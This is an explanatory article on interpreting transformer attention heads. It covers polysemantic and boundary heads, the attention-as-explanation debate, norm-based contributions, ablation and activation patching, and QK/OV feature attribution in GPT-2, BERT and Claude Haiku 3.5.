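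Luger and colleagues later viewed one of these heads on a broad corpus, where it also linked the two tokens of a year and the parts of long words. In "interpretability", for example, the token "ability" attends to "interpret". The prose in the line-breaking study presumably contained years and long words too, but nobody studying line breaks had a reason to look at how the head handled them.

Three behaviours that look different to us could be a single behaviour of the head, if it turns the different tokens into similar vectors. To check this, Luger and colleagues selected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output vectors were longest and collected the queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. They projected each set onto the few directions in which it varied most, using principal component analysis (PCA), and coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, for example whether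 a three-digit token directly followed a "1". In all three projections, the colours fell into separate clusters. Because the projections did not use the rules, this separation is evidence that the head treats the three cases differently.

The researchers acknowledge that separate clusters in PCA do not prove that the head has separate behaviours. Vectors can differ in a direction that doesn't affect the attention weights, and PCA would still show separate clusters. PCA can also miss a difference outside the few directions it keeps. Choosing pairs with long output vectors leaves out anything the head does weakly. As a stricter test, the researchers suggest splitting the head into several heads with one behaviour each and checking whether these together reproduce the original.

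The researchers knew the three behaviours but still could not predict them. When they broke down the attention scores for individual years into features, they found a feature for "1" paired with a feature for the three digits after it, which did not indicate the cut-off after 1986.

A wider view of the data can also suggest experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the line-breaking heads on other kinds of text, heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended instead to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. In these files, the count for a line may need to start somewhere other than the line break. They then inserted "@@" into an ordinary prose prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it there too, and the model became worse at predicting the line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only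 a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators.

### How common are heads with several jobs?

A head that carries out several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues found only 14 heads whose ten main features were all closely related, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They also checked one case without using features. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. They wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 2 worsened performance the most on both tasks.

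The 90% figure is rough because it depends on people judging whether ten features belong together, and they can miss a common theme if it is too abstract. For example, quizzes, dialogues and requests to classify sentiment activate completely different features in the Claude Haiku 3.5 head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, so someone looking for related features might well call the head polysemantic. But PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters, and Luger and colleagues lean towards the view that the head has a single general job, though they are not convinced.

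*Copy Suppression* describes a clearer exception in GPT-2 small. Head 7 in layer 10 has one main role across all the kinds of text the model trained on. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that token less likely. This explanation accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found only that the head systematically favoured wrong answers, which was hard to explain until researchers studied it on ordinary text.

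A broad corpus can show that a head has additional functions, or that a single function explains several odd observations. In both cases, a label based on one task is misleading. For example, if a grid of heads labels a cell "line width", the label is wrong whenever that head is active on a year or a long word.

### What the other heads do at the same token

The line-breaking study is also the best evidence for the fourth claim. To predict a line break, the model has to compute how many characters are left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several are in the same layer, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line.

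Someone who opened only one of them would underestimate the model. The output of the first boundary head is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so it can't tell the model whether a ten-letter word fits. The other heads vary most where the first one varies little:

| Boundary head | Characters left where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

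The sum of the three outputs in the residual stream distinguishes all the distances. The earlier step of counting characters works similarly. The combined outputs of five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the character count, and those of eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%.

A grid of scores would fail here as well. Three heads that each do a different part of a task might appear as three bright cells next to each other, which look like copies of the same head. To see the difference, a reader has to open all three on the same text and compare their outputs. Heads that depend on what earlier heads have written are even harder to interpret, because opening them side by side doesn't show the connection.

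### Does automatic attribution make the overview unnecessary?

If a program like Tufanov and colleagues' LM Transparency Tool can pick out the heads that contributed to a prediction, there seems little point in drawing the other thousand.

I think this is largely right for explaining a single prediction. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without automatic attribution. They trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors and swapped vectors between runs, but made little progress. An attribution graph, a diagram of the features that influence one another on a given prompt, then led them to the first boundary head more directly than any grid of attention scores would have.

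The objection is much weaker for questions about the whole model, such as how many heads are dormant or whether a head that is idle on this prompt is idle on every prompt. Those questions are about the heads that the program leaves out. Attribution for single examples can also miss the limits of a behaviour, as it did with the years after 1986.

The LM Transparency Tool also relies on an overview, since its users reach single heads through a graph of the whole prediction. Attribution has improved the choice of what to show first, but users still move between the whole and the single head.

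### Do these displays help people?

The argument so far concerns what the displays contain, and people could still misread them. There seems to be no controlled study comparing how well separate groups understand a model when given a display of all heads, a display of single heads, or both. The evidence for AttentionViz and HeadVis consists of interviews and of case studies by their developers. The nearest experiments tested related displays, with mixed results.

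*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested attention maps for models that answer questions about images. Users saw an image, a question and an attention map, and judged whether the model would answer correctly. They did no better than a group that saw only the image and the question. Users tended to expect a right answer when the attention fell on the relevant part of the image, but a model can attend to the right place and still be wrong.

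*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. Users had to predict how a classifier would respond when part of an image was covered. With ordinary heat maps, which show one explanation, average scores were slightly lower than with no explanation. A diagram that showed several alternative explanations together raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. This fits the idea that people need to see more than one part of a model's reasoning at once. However, the diagram also showed what happens when patches of the image are missing, and the gain may have come from that because it is very close to the task. The study also didn't involve attention heads.

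When a display colours the tokens of a text, other features can also affect how important each token seems. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) asked crowd workers how important highlighted words were. Their ratings depended on the highlighting, but also on word length, sentence length and how many such displays they had already seen. Readers of an attention display might likewise judge a long token such as "interpret" to be more important than a short one such as "1" when both have the same colour. The study compensated for the effects of word length and repeated exposure by adjusting the display, but none of the attention tools described here is known to do this.

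A proper test of attention-head displays would be fairly easy to design. Participants could use different displays to predict which heads a model can lose on a given text without changing its answer, and researchers could then check the predictions by ablating those heads.

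## What an attention map leaves out

Suppose a model continues "The report about the artists" with "has" instead of "have", and one head's map has a bright cell linking "artists" back to "report". The bright cell shows only that the head gave "report" a large weight. Checking whether "report" also contributed a lot to the head's output requires the value vectors. To test whether the model chose "has" because of that contribution, we have to change something in the model and see whether the answer changes.

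### From weight to contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the vector that each token adds to a head's output. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the constants that some models add, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O\rVert$$

Suppose the head gives "report" a weight of 0.6 and "artists" a weight of 0.4, and their value vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2.0 after the output projection. The sizes of their contributions are then 0.06 and 0.8. The cell for "report" is brighter, but "artists" contributes about 13 times as much to the head's output.

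Kobayashi and colleagues compared weights and contributions in the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the norms of the projected value vectors was 22% of their mean, so weights and contributions usually differ moderately. In the most variable head, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two equally bright cells could differ in contribution by a factor of 13.

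Weight and contribution differed most at BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage and often serves as a sink. The more weight it received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), and its contribution was generally small. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so weight barely predicted vector length. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but did not receive systematically less weight, so an attention map tends to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

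They also tested the measure against human judgement. In a model that translates German into English, they paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution, and compared the pairs with ones that people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. The lower error rate shows closer agreement with human ideas about translation, but it does not show how much the model relied on each word.

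The same measure works for a whole layer. Adding up the vectors that all heads take from a token, and only then measuring the length, gives

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h W_O^h \Bigr\rVert$$

This avoids the main problem with averaged attention maps, because a dormant head adds only a short vector to the sum, no matter how bright its first column is.

But a norm doesn't measure direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (0.8, 0), (−0.7, 0) and (0, 0.3). The head's output is their sum, (0.1, 0.3). The first two contributions are the longest, but they nearly cancel. Ferrando and colleagues describe an alternative that ranks tokens by how close their contributions are to the output. The distances are 0.76, 0.85 and 0.10, so the third token ranks first, although its contribution is the shortest. Neither method can determine whether later layers use the head's output.

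### Why a column's label can mislead

A map labels each column with a word, but the vectors a head reads mix information from several tokens from the second layer on. For example, the induction head described earlier attends to "enea" because of what a previous-token head has copied there.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 pairs of sentences, with 58 tokens per pair on average. They calculated how strongly the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, and divided by the total over all tokens:

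$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens had equal shares, each would have 1.7%, so a position's own token still stands out in the last layer. But nearly 90% of the sensitivity is to other tokens, mostly nearby ones.

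Brunner and colleagues also found that the original token remains easy to identify. They trained a linear map to turn each final vector back into its input vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. This picked the right token 93% of the time. Both results can be true because a small part of a vector can be enough to identify a word while the rest holds other information. The label therefore names the right word, but a head that attends to that position may be reading the other information. In a late layer, a head that attends to "artists" could be reading that "report" is singular.

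BERT has no causal mask, so these percentages may not apply to models that generate text. In those models, the first token receives no information from other tokens, so its label is accurate in every layer.

### "Attention is not Explanation"

The third claim, that an answer depended on the tokens with the most attention, led to a well-known dispute. It began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mostly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

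They first compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the answer responds to a small change in each word. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table also includes a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Where two figures appear, each is for texts with a different correct answer.

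| Task | BiLSTM | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Full film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Questions about news | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Attention matched the gradients much better when each vector contained information about only one word. This suggests that mixing information across words causes much of the mismatch, since a BiLSTM's vectors already include context when they reach the attention layer. For the BiLSTM, the correlations between attention and the effect of deleting each word were similarly weak.

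Next, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer often barely changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. Patients whom the model classified as having diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in their notes were decisive.

Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the altered one highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. A reader who saw only the altered map would have attributed that output to "was".

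### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the model that computes attention, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that several explanations of one answer can be valid, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

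"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests on BiLSTM classifiers. The first fixed the attention weights to be uniform, to check whether the models needed attention at all. Accuracy hardly dropped on two news tasks, so the rest of the study excluded them. If a model works just as well with uniform weights, its learned attention weights can't explain much about its predictions.

In the second test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much its attention weights normally vary. The weights stayed similar on sentences from film reviews, but varied so much on the notes of patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's very different weights looked less remarkable.

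The third test gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The fourth test trained a complete rival model, the adversary, to give the same answers as the original with different attention. For each text, it minimised

$$\text{difference in answers} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

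where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different attention. The researchers then tested the adversary's weights in the simple model as well. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
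| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the trained weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights mostly helped the simple model little, except on the anaemia task, where they were also closer to the BiLSTM's original weights.

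But on full film reviews, one adversary performed as well as the original model, with an F1 score of 0.906, although its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of how a model reached its answer. They distinguish such a faithful explanation from a plausible one, which makes sense to people but may not match what the model did.

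The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the answer does not necessarily depend on a bright word, and they acknowledged that a trained model might never produce their altered attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention contains useful information about which words matter. Neither paper gives a way to tell from a single map whether the answer depended on a particular bright cell.

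*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who removed tokens and recorded how quickly the model's decision changed. Ranking tokens by attention weight combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by weight alone. The gradient measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight, which an attention map does not show.

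### What carries over to language models

The result with uniform weights does not apply to ordinary transformers. A BiLSTM already moves information between words before its attention layer, so it can work with uniform attention. In an ordinary transformer, attention is the only way for one token to affect another, and uniform weights would prevent the model from copying a particular earlier token.

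An attention map is a weaker guide to the answer in a transformer than in the BiLSTM classifiers, where everything the answer depended on passed through one attention layer. In a transformer language model, a head's output is one of thousands of terms in the residual stream, and later layers can leave it unused or counteract it.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same output in transformers too. Suppose a head has two-dimensional value vectors, and the four tokens of a text have the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of (0, 0), and so do 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The two attention maps highlight different tokens, but the rest of the model receives the same vector.

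In general, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output whenever a token attends to at least two more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. The heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have 128 dimensions, so for the last token of a 1,000-token text there are at least 871 independent ways to do this.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the model's queries and keys produced one particular set of weights and not the others. The proof therefore doesn't make a map wrong about where the head attended, but it does mean that part of the map's pattern may have no effect on anything that follows. Brunner and colleagues remove that part to get what they call effective attention. In the four-token example, the effective attention is zero everywhere. In BERT, removing that part eliminated the heavy attention to separator tokens in the middle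 layers, which agrees with the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

Effective attention also has drawbacks. It can be negative, and for texts shorter than the head dimension it is usually identical to ordinary attention, so it can't correct a map of a short text. Kobayashi and colleagues also point out that it only removes weights that cancel out and doesn't account for the lengths of the remaining vectors.

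Brunner and colleagues also cite a finding by Pruthi and colleagues that people can manipulate models with self-attention, the kind of attention transformers use, to produce different attention maps with very little loss of accuracy. A developer could therefore train a model whose maps hide its use of a sensitive word.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether forcing more attention onto articles, prepositions and punctuation marks would improve a model's performance. They added a constant to these tokens' scores before the softmax, in every head and every layer. At the strongest setting, attention to the tokens rose by 16–24%, but GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B, another small open model, had gains at short distances and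 losses at longer ones that roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya's results call for caution because they confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions apart, and some of the results come from just two runs. They added a constant of 2, which multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by 7.4, so a rise of at most 24% is puzzling unless these tokens already received most of the attention. The test also changed all heads at once, so it can't rule out that attention in a few particular heads matters a great deal.

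They also argue that how quickly a model's average attention fades with distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts. But the comparison they consider strongest is evidence against this. Attention faded faster in Llama-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and Llama was also worse at picking out the right name among four from 80 tokens back (58.5% of trials against 84.0%). The results within each model support their view better, since both models retrieved names more reliably from 80 tokens back than from 10, although average attention was far lower at 80. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so these results are not conclusive.

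Two other methods show that attention weights can help predict what an answer depends on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor that takes the weights of different heads as separate inputs and combines them to estimate the effect of removing parts of the source text. It worked about as well as earlier methods that need much more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies a similar idea to images. For each head, it averages the attention from a passage of the model's reasoning to a region of the image. It uses these averages to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 averages for each passage and region.

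These results are consistent with the earlier criticism, because both methods use the effects of real removals to learn which heads to rely on, and a person looking at a map doesn't have that information. The image method learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so its predictions may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

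Researchers still use attention as an explanation without any learned combination. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the attention weights over the sentences of a legal case to explain which laws the model predicts are relevant. It then deletes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change. That check is much better evidence than the weights alone, although deleting a sentence tests the effect of the text rather than that of any particular head.

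### Removing a head or a single connection

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers moved from looking at heads to intervening on them, mainly by ablation. Zeroing a head's output can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, reduces this risk. It doesn't remove the risk, though. If a head outputs (1, 0) on half of all texts and (−1, 0) on the other half, its average is (0, 0), which it never outputs, so mean ablation of that head is identical to zero ablation.

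Ablating a whole head also doesn't isolate the effect of one bright cell. To test only the link from "artists" to "report", one can subtract the contribution of "report" from the head output. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this removes a vector of length 0.06. Masking "report" before the softmax instead shifts its weight to "artists", whose contribution rises from 0.8 to 2.0. The output then changes by about 1.2, twenty times as much, and almost all of the change comes from "artists". Someone who masked the cell and saw a different answer could wrongly conclude that the model had relied on "report".

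### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different text. Researchers usually choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The report about the artists" and "The reports about the artists". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the singular prompt and save the output of the head.
2. Run the model on the plural prompt and record its preference between "has" and "have".
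3. Run the plural prompt again, replace the head's output with the saved one, and see how far the preference moves towards "has".

The preference is the score of "has" minus the score of "have". Ferrando and colleagues recommend such comparisons because a single token's probability mixes several influences, including grammar and meaning. If $d$ is this difference, the share of the effect that the head restores is

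$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{plural}}}{d_{\text{singular}} - d_{\text{plural}}}$$

Suppose the value is 3 for the singular prompt, −3 for the plural prompt and 0 after patching. The head then restores half of the difference.

Researchers can also patch only the head's attention weights or only its value vectors. Suppose the head attends to the second word equally strongly in both prompts and copies whether that word is singular or plural. Patching the attention weights then changes nothing, while patching the value vectors changes the verb. The two attention maps would be identical, even though this head makes the answers differ.

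Patching in the opposite direction, from the plural run into the singular one, can give a different result. Suppose two heads detect a singular subject:

| How the model uses the two heads | Patch one singular output into the plural run | Patch one plural output into the singular run |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "has" if either head detects a singular | Changes "have" to "has" | No change |
| Writes "has" only if both heads detect a singular | No change | Changes "has" to "have" |

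A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss both heads. The choice of prompts also limits the test, because patching detects only components whose outputs differ between the two runs. If a head signals in both runs that a verb comes next, patching it has no effect, even if the model would stop producing verbs without it. Patching also mixes activations from two runs, so it can put the model into a state that no real text would produce.

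### When other heads compensate

Kadem and Zheng point out that measuring each component's importance separately assumes that its effect doesn't depend on the others. This assumption often fails in a transformer, because later components respond to the output of earlier ones. For example, removing one of two redundant heads may not change the answer, even though removing both ruins it.

Sometimes a head begins to contribute only after another is disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup heads in GPT-2 small that took over when the researchers removed the heads that normally supply a name. Similarly, in the retrieval experiments described earlier, masking active heads made some others become active in their place.

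A model can compensate for a removed head without having a spare one. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, for example, responds to what earlier layers predict. Suppose an earlier head raises a name's score by 3 and the suppression head then lowers it by 1. Removing the earlier head leaves nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The rescaling before the final scores can have a similar effect. If removing a head shortens the residual stream vector, rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

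One can measure the compensation by recording the outputs of all later components in a normal run and holding them at those values while removing the head. In the suppression example, the score then falls by 3 instead of 2, so the suppression head compensates for 1.

Testing heads in pairs can reveal some redundancy, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and three or more heads may share a task. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that the head did nothing or that other heads made up for its loss. The length of the head's output vector helps to tell these apart. If it was very short, as in the study that zeroed dormant heads, there was probably little to replace. If it was long, the head did write something into the residual stream, and the next test is to remove it together with similar heads and see whether the answer changes.

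## What a head responds to and how heads build on one another

Ablation and patching can show that a head matters, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. The words on the attention map may not explain this either. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The "a" has no obvious connection with Ivory Coast, but the vector at its position also holds information from earlier tokens.

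Two related methods describe such vectors by their features. QK attribution breaks down the score that determines where a head attends, and OV attribution breaks down what the head copies from there.

### QK attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used QK attribution to study Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer, which writes the vector at position $i$ as a sum of features:

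$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\,d_m + b + e_i$$

Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and its activation $f_m(i)$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The bias $b$ is the same for every token, and the error $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Putting these sums into the formula for the attention score gives one term for each pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\,\frac{d_m W_Q W_K^{\top} d_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

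The fraction depends only on the model's weights, except in models with rotary embeddings, where it also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The terms add up to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size to see which features produced it.

Luger and colleagues applied this to the rhyme head, an induction head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The table uses invented numbers to show how such terms might add up, with activations in brackets.

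| Query feature | Key: line break after an "ee" sound (3) | Key: any line break (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "ea" sound at the end of a line (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Any line of verse (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The score is 5.8. At a line break after a word that doesn't rhyme, the first key feature is absent and the score is 0.7. The difference of 5.1 gives the rhyming line break about 160 times as much weight.

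### OV attribution

If a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$, the amount that feature $n$ at the attended token adds to feature $t$ in the head's output is

$$a_{ij}\,f_n(j)\;d_n W_V W_O\, d_t^{\top}$$

In the rhyme head, the largest term leads from a feature for "the current token is a line break" to one for "a line break comes next". The same is true of an induction head that copies literally, so only the rhyme head's QK circuit is unusual. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

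Several heads can carry information between the same two features. To compare them, Kamath and colleagues multiply the expression above by the activation of the target feature and call the result a head loading. Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2 and the target feature 1. The first head connects them with a strength of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.4. The second has a strength of 0.01 and an attention weight of 0.9. Their loadings are 0.4 and 0.018, so the second head contributes far less even though its cell is brighter.

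Head loadings and QK attribution provide information missing from earlier attribution graphs, which treated the attention weights as fixed and added up all the heads. Kamath and colleagues use the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier graph linked the model's prediction of "Sally" to the first "Sally", but it didn't explain why any head attended there. QK attribution showed that a small set of heads combined two kinds of match, one with names in general and one with the names of aunts and uncles.

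To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

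### The answer selection head

The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is harder to describe because its activations form a single cloud in a PCA plot.

Kamath and colleagues had already examined heads of this kind on a question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A feature at the final token, which indicates that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, interacted with a "correct answer" feature at 1945. The constant bias on the query side also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Suppressing this feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one affected the model's answer as this account predicts. It remained unclear how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from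 other tokens.

Luger and colleagues then ran attributions for the answer selection head on other kinds of text. Its OV circuit always copied the content stored at the attended token. Its QK circuit matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. These features varied with the kind of text, which raised the question of whether the head treats them as equivalent.

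To check, they multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave similar keys. The closest features all represented some kind of relevant content, although they were almost perpendicular to the original in the residual stream. For example, if $W_K$ has the rows (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), the perpendicular features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) become the keys (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which point in nearly the same direction. When they ran the same check on a year feature in the line width head, they found only other year features.

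These results fit a head with one general job, but they cover only a handful of examples. Luger and colleagues also don't describe the job precisely enough to test the description on new texts, because "relevant content" could describe almost anything a head copies.

### Heads that check a statement

Kamath and colleagues also found a case where the answer depends on which heads attend. Claude Haiku 3.5 answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour, as they had expected.

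Instead, two groups of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the concordance heads, yellow and banana features together raise the attention score, while red and banana features together lower it. In the discordance heads, these effects are reversed. Each group then writes different features into the residual stream, which lead to "yes" or "no".

In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "no". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. An overview of all heads could therefore show a difference between a true and a false statement, but readers would need QK attribution to explain it.

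### A head that avoids a country's own cities

The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" is the middle-layer head described earlier that responds mostly to places. Several examples contradict the natural guess that it links things that belong together. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for his time with the Nets. Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences containing one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

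In 98% of the 185 test sentences described earlier, the country's name attended more to the one foreign city than to any of its own four cities. If the head's attention were unrelated to countries, we would expect about 20%.

To find the cause, Luger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between vectors for countries and cities. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the queries and keys, they first subtracted the average over all countries or all cities.

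| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of other cities | +0.01 |

The head's query and key matrices therefore reverse the relation between a country and its cities. The similarity with foreign cities is close to zero, so in these sentences the head seems mainly to suppress a country's own cities. The softmax can turn this suppression into attention to the foreign city. If the four local cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, then, ignoring all other tokens, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.65 and each local city gets 0.09.

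### How an earlier head supplied the Zambian feature

The text was about Zambia, and the only other country it mentioned was Ivory Coast. The largest QK term from "Ivory" to "a" paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10.

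The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, so these countries usually attend to "a" more than Zambia does, as the researchers expected. But at least half of these replacements still removed more than two-thirds of the attention, so something else about "Ivory Coast" probably contributes too.

The only earlier word in the text connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head picks up at "a".

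This is an example of composition, in which one head writes information into the residual stream and a head in a later layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

| Kind | Where the earlier output enters the later head | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query, so it changes what the later head matches | One head copies the topic of a question to its last token, and a later head attends from there to related words |
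| K-composition | The key, so it changes which positions attract attention | One head writes a Zambian feature at "a", and a later head attends to "a" because of it |
| V-composition | The value, so it changes what the later head copies | One head copies the label "B" to "1945", and a later head copies it on from there |

For K-composition, we can calculate how much the earlier head changes the later head's score. Suppose the earlier head gives position $k$ a weight of $a'_{jk}$ when it processes position $j$, and write $W'_V$ and $W'_O$ for its matrices. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, it changes the later head's score for position $j$ by

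$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{a'_{jk}\; q_i\cdot\left(x_k W'_V W'_O W_K\right)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If the earlier head raises the score by 6 when all its attention is on "chikumbuso", it raises the score by 3 when half its attention is there. Adding 3 to the score multiplies its exponential in the softmax by about 20.

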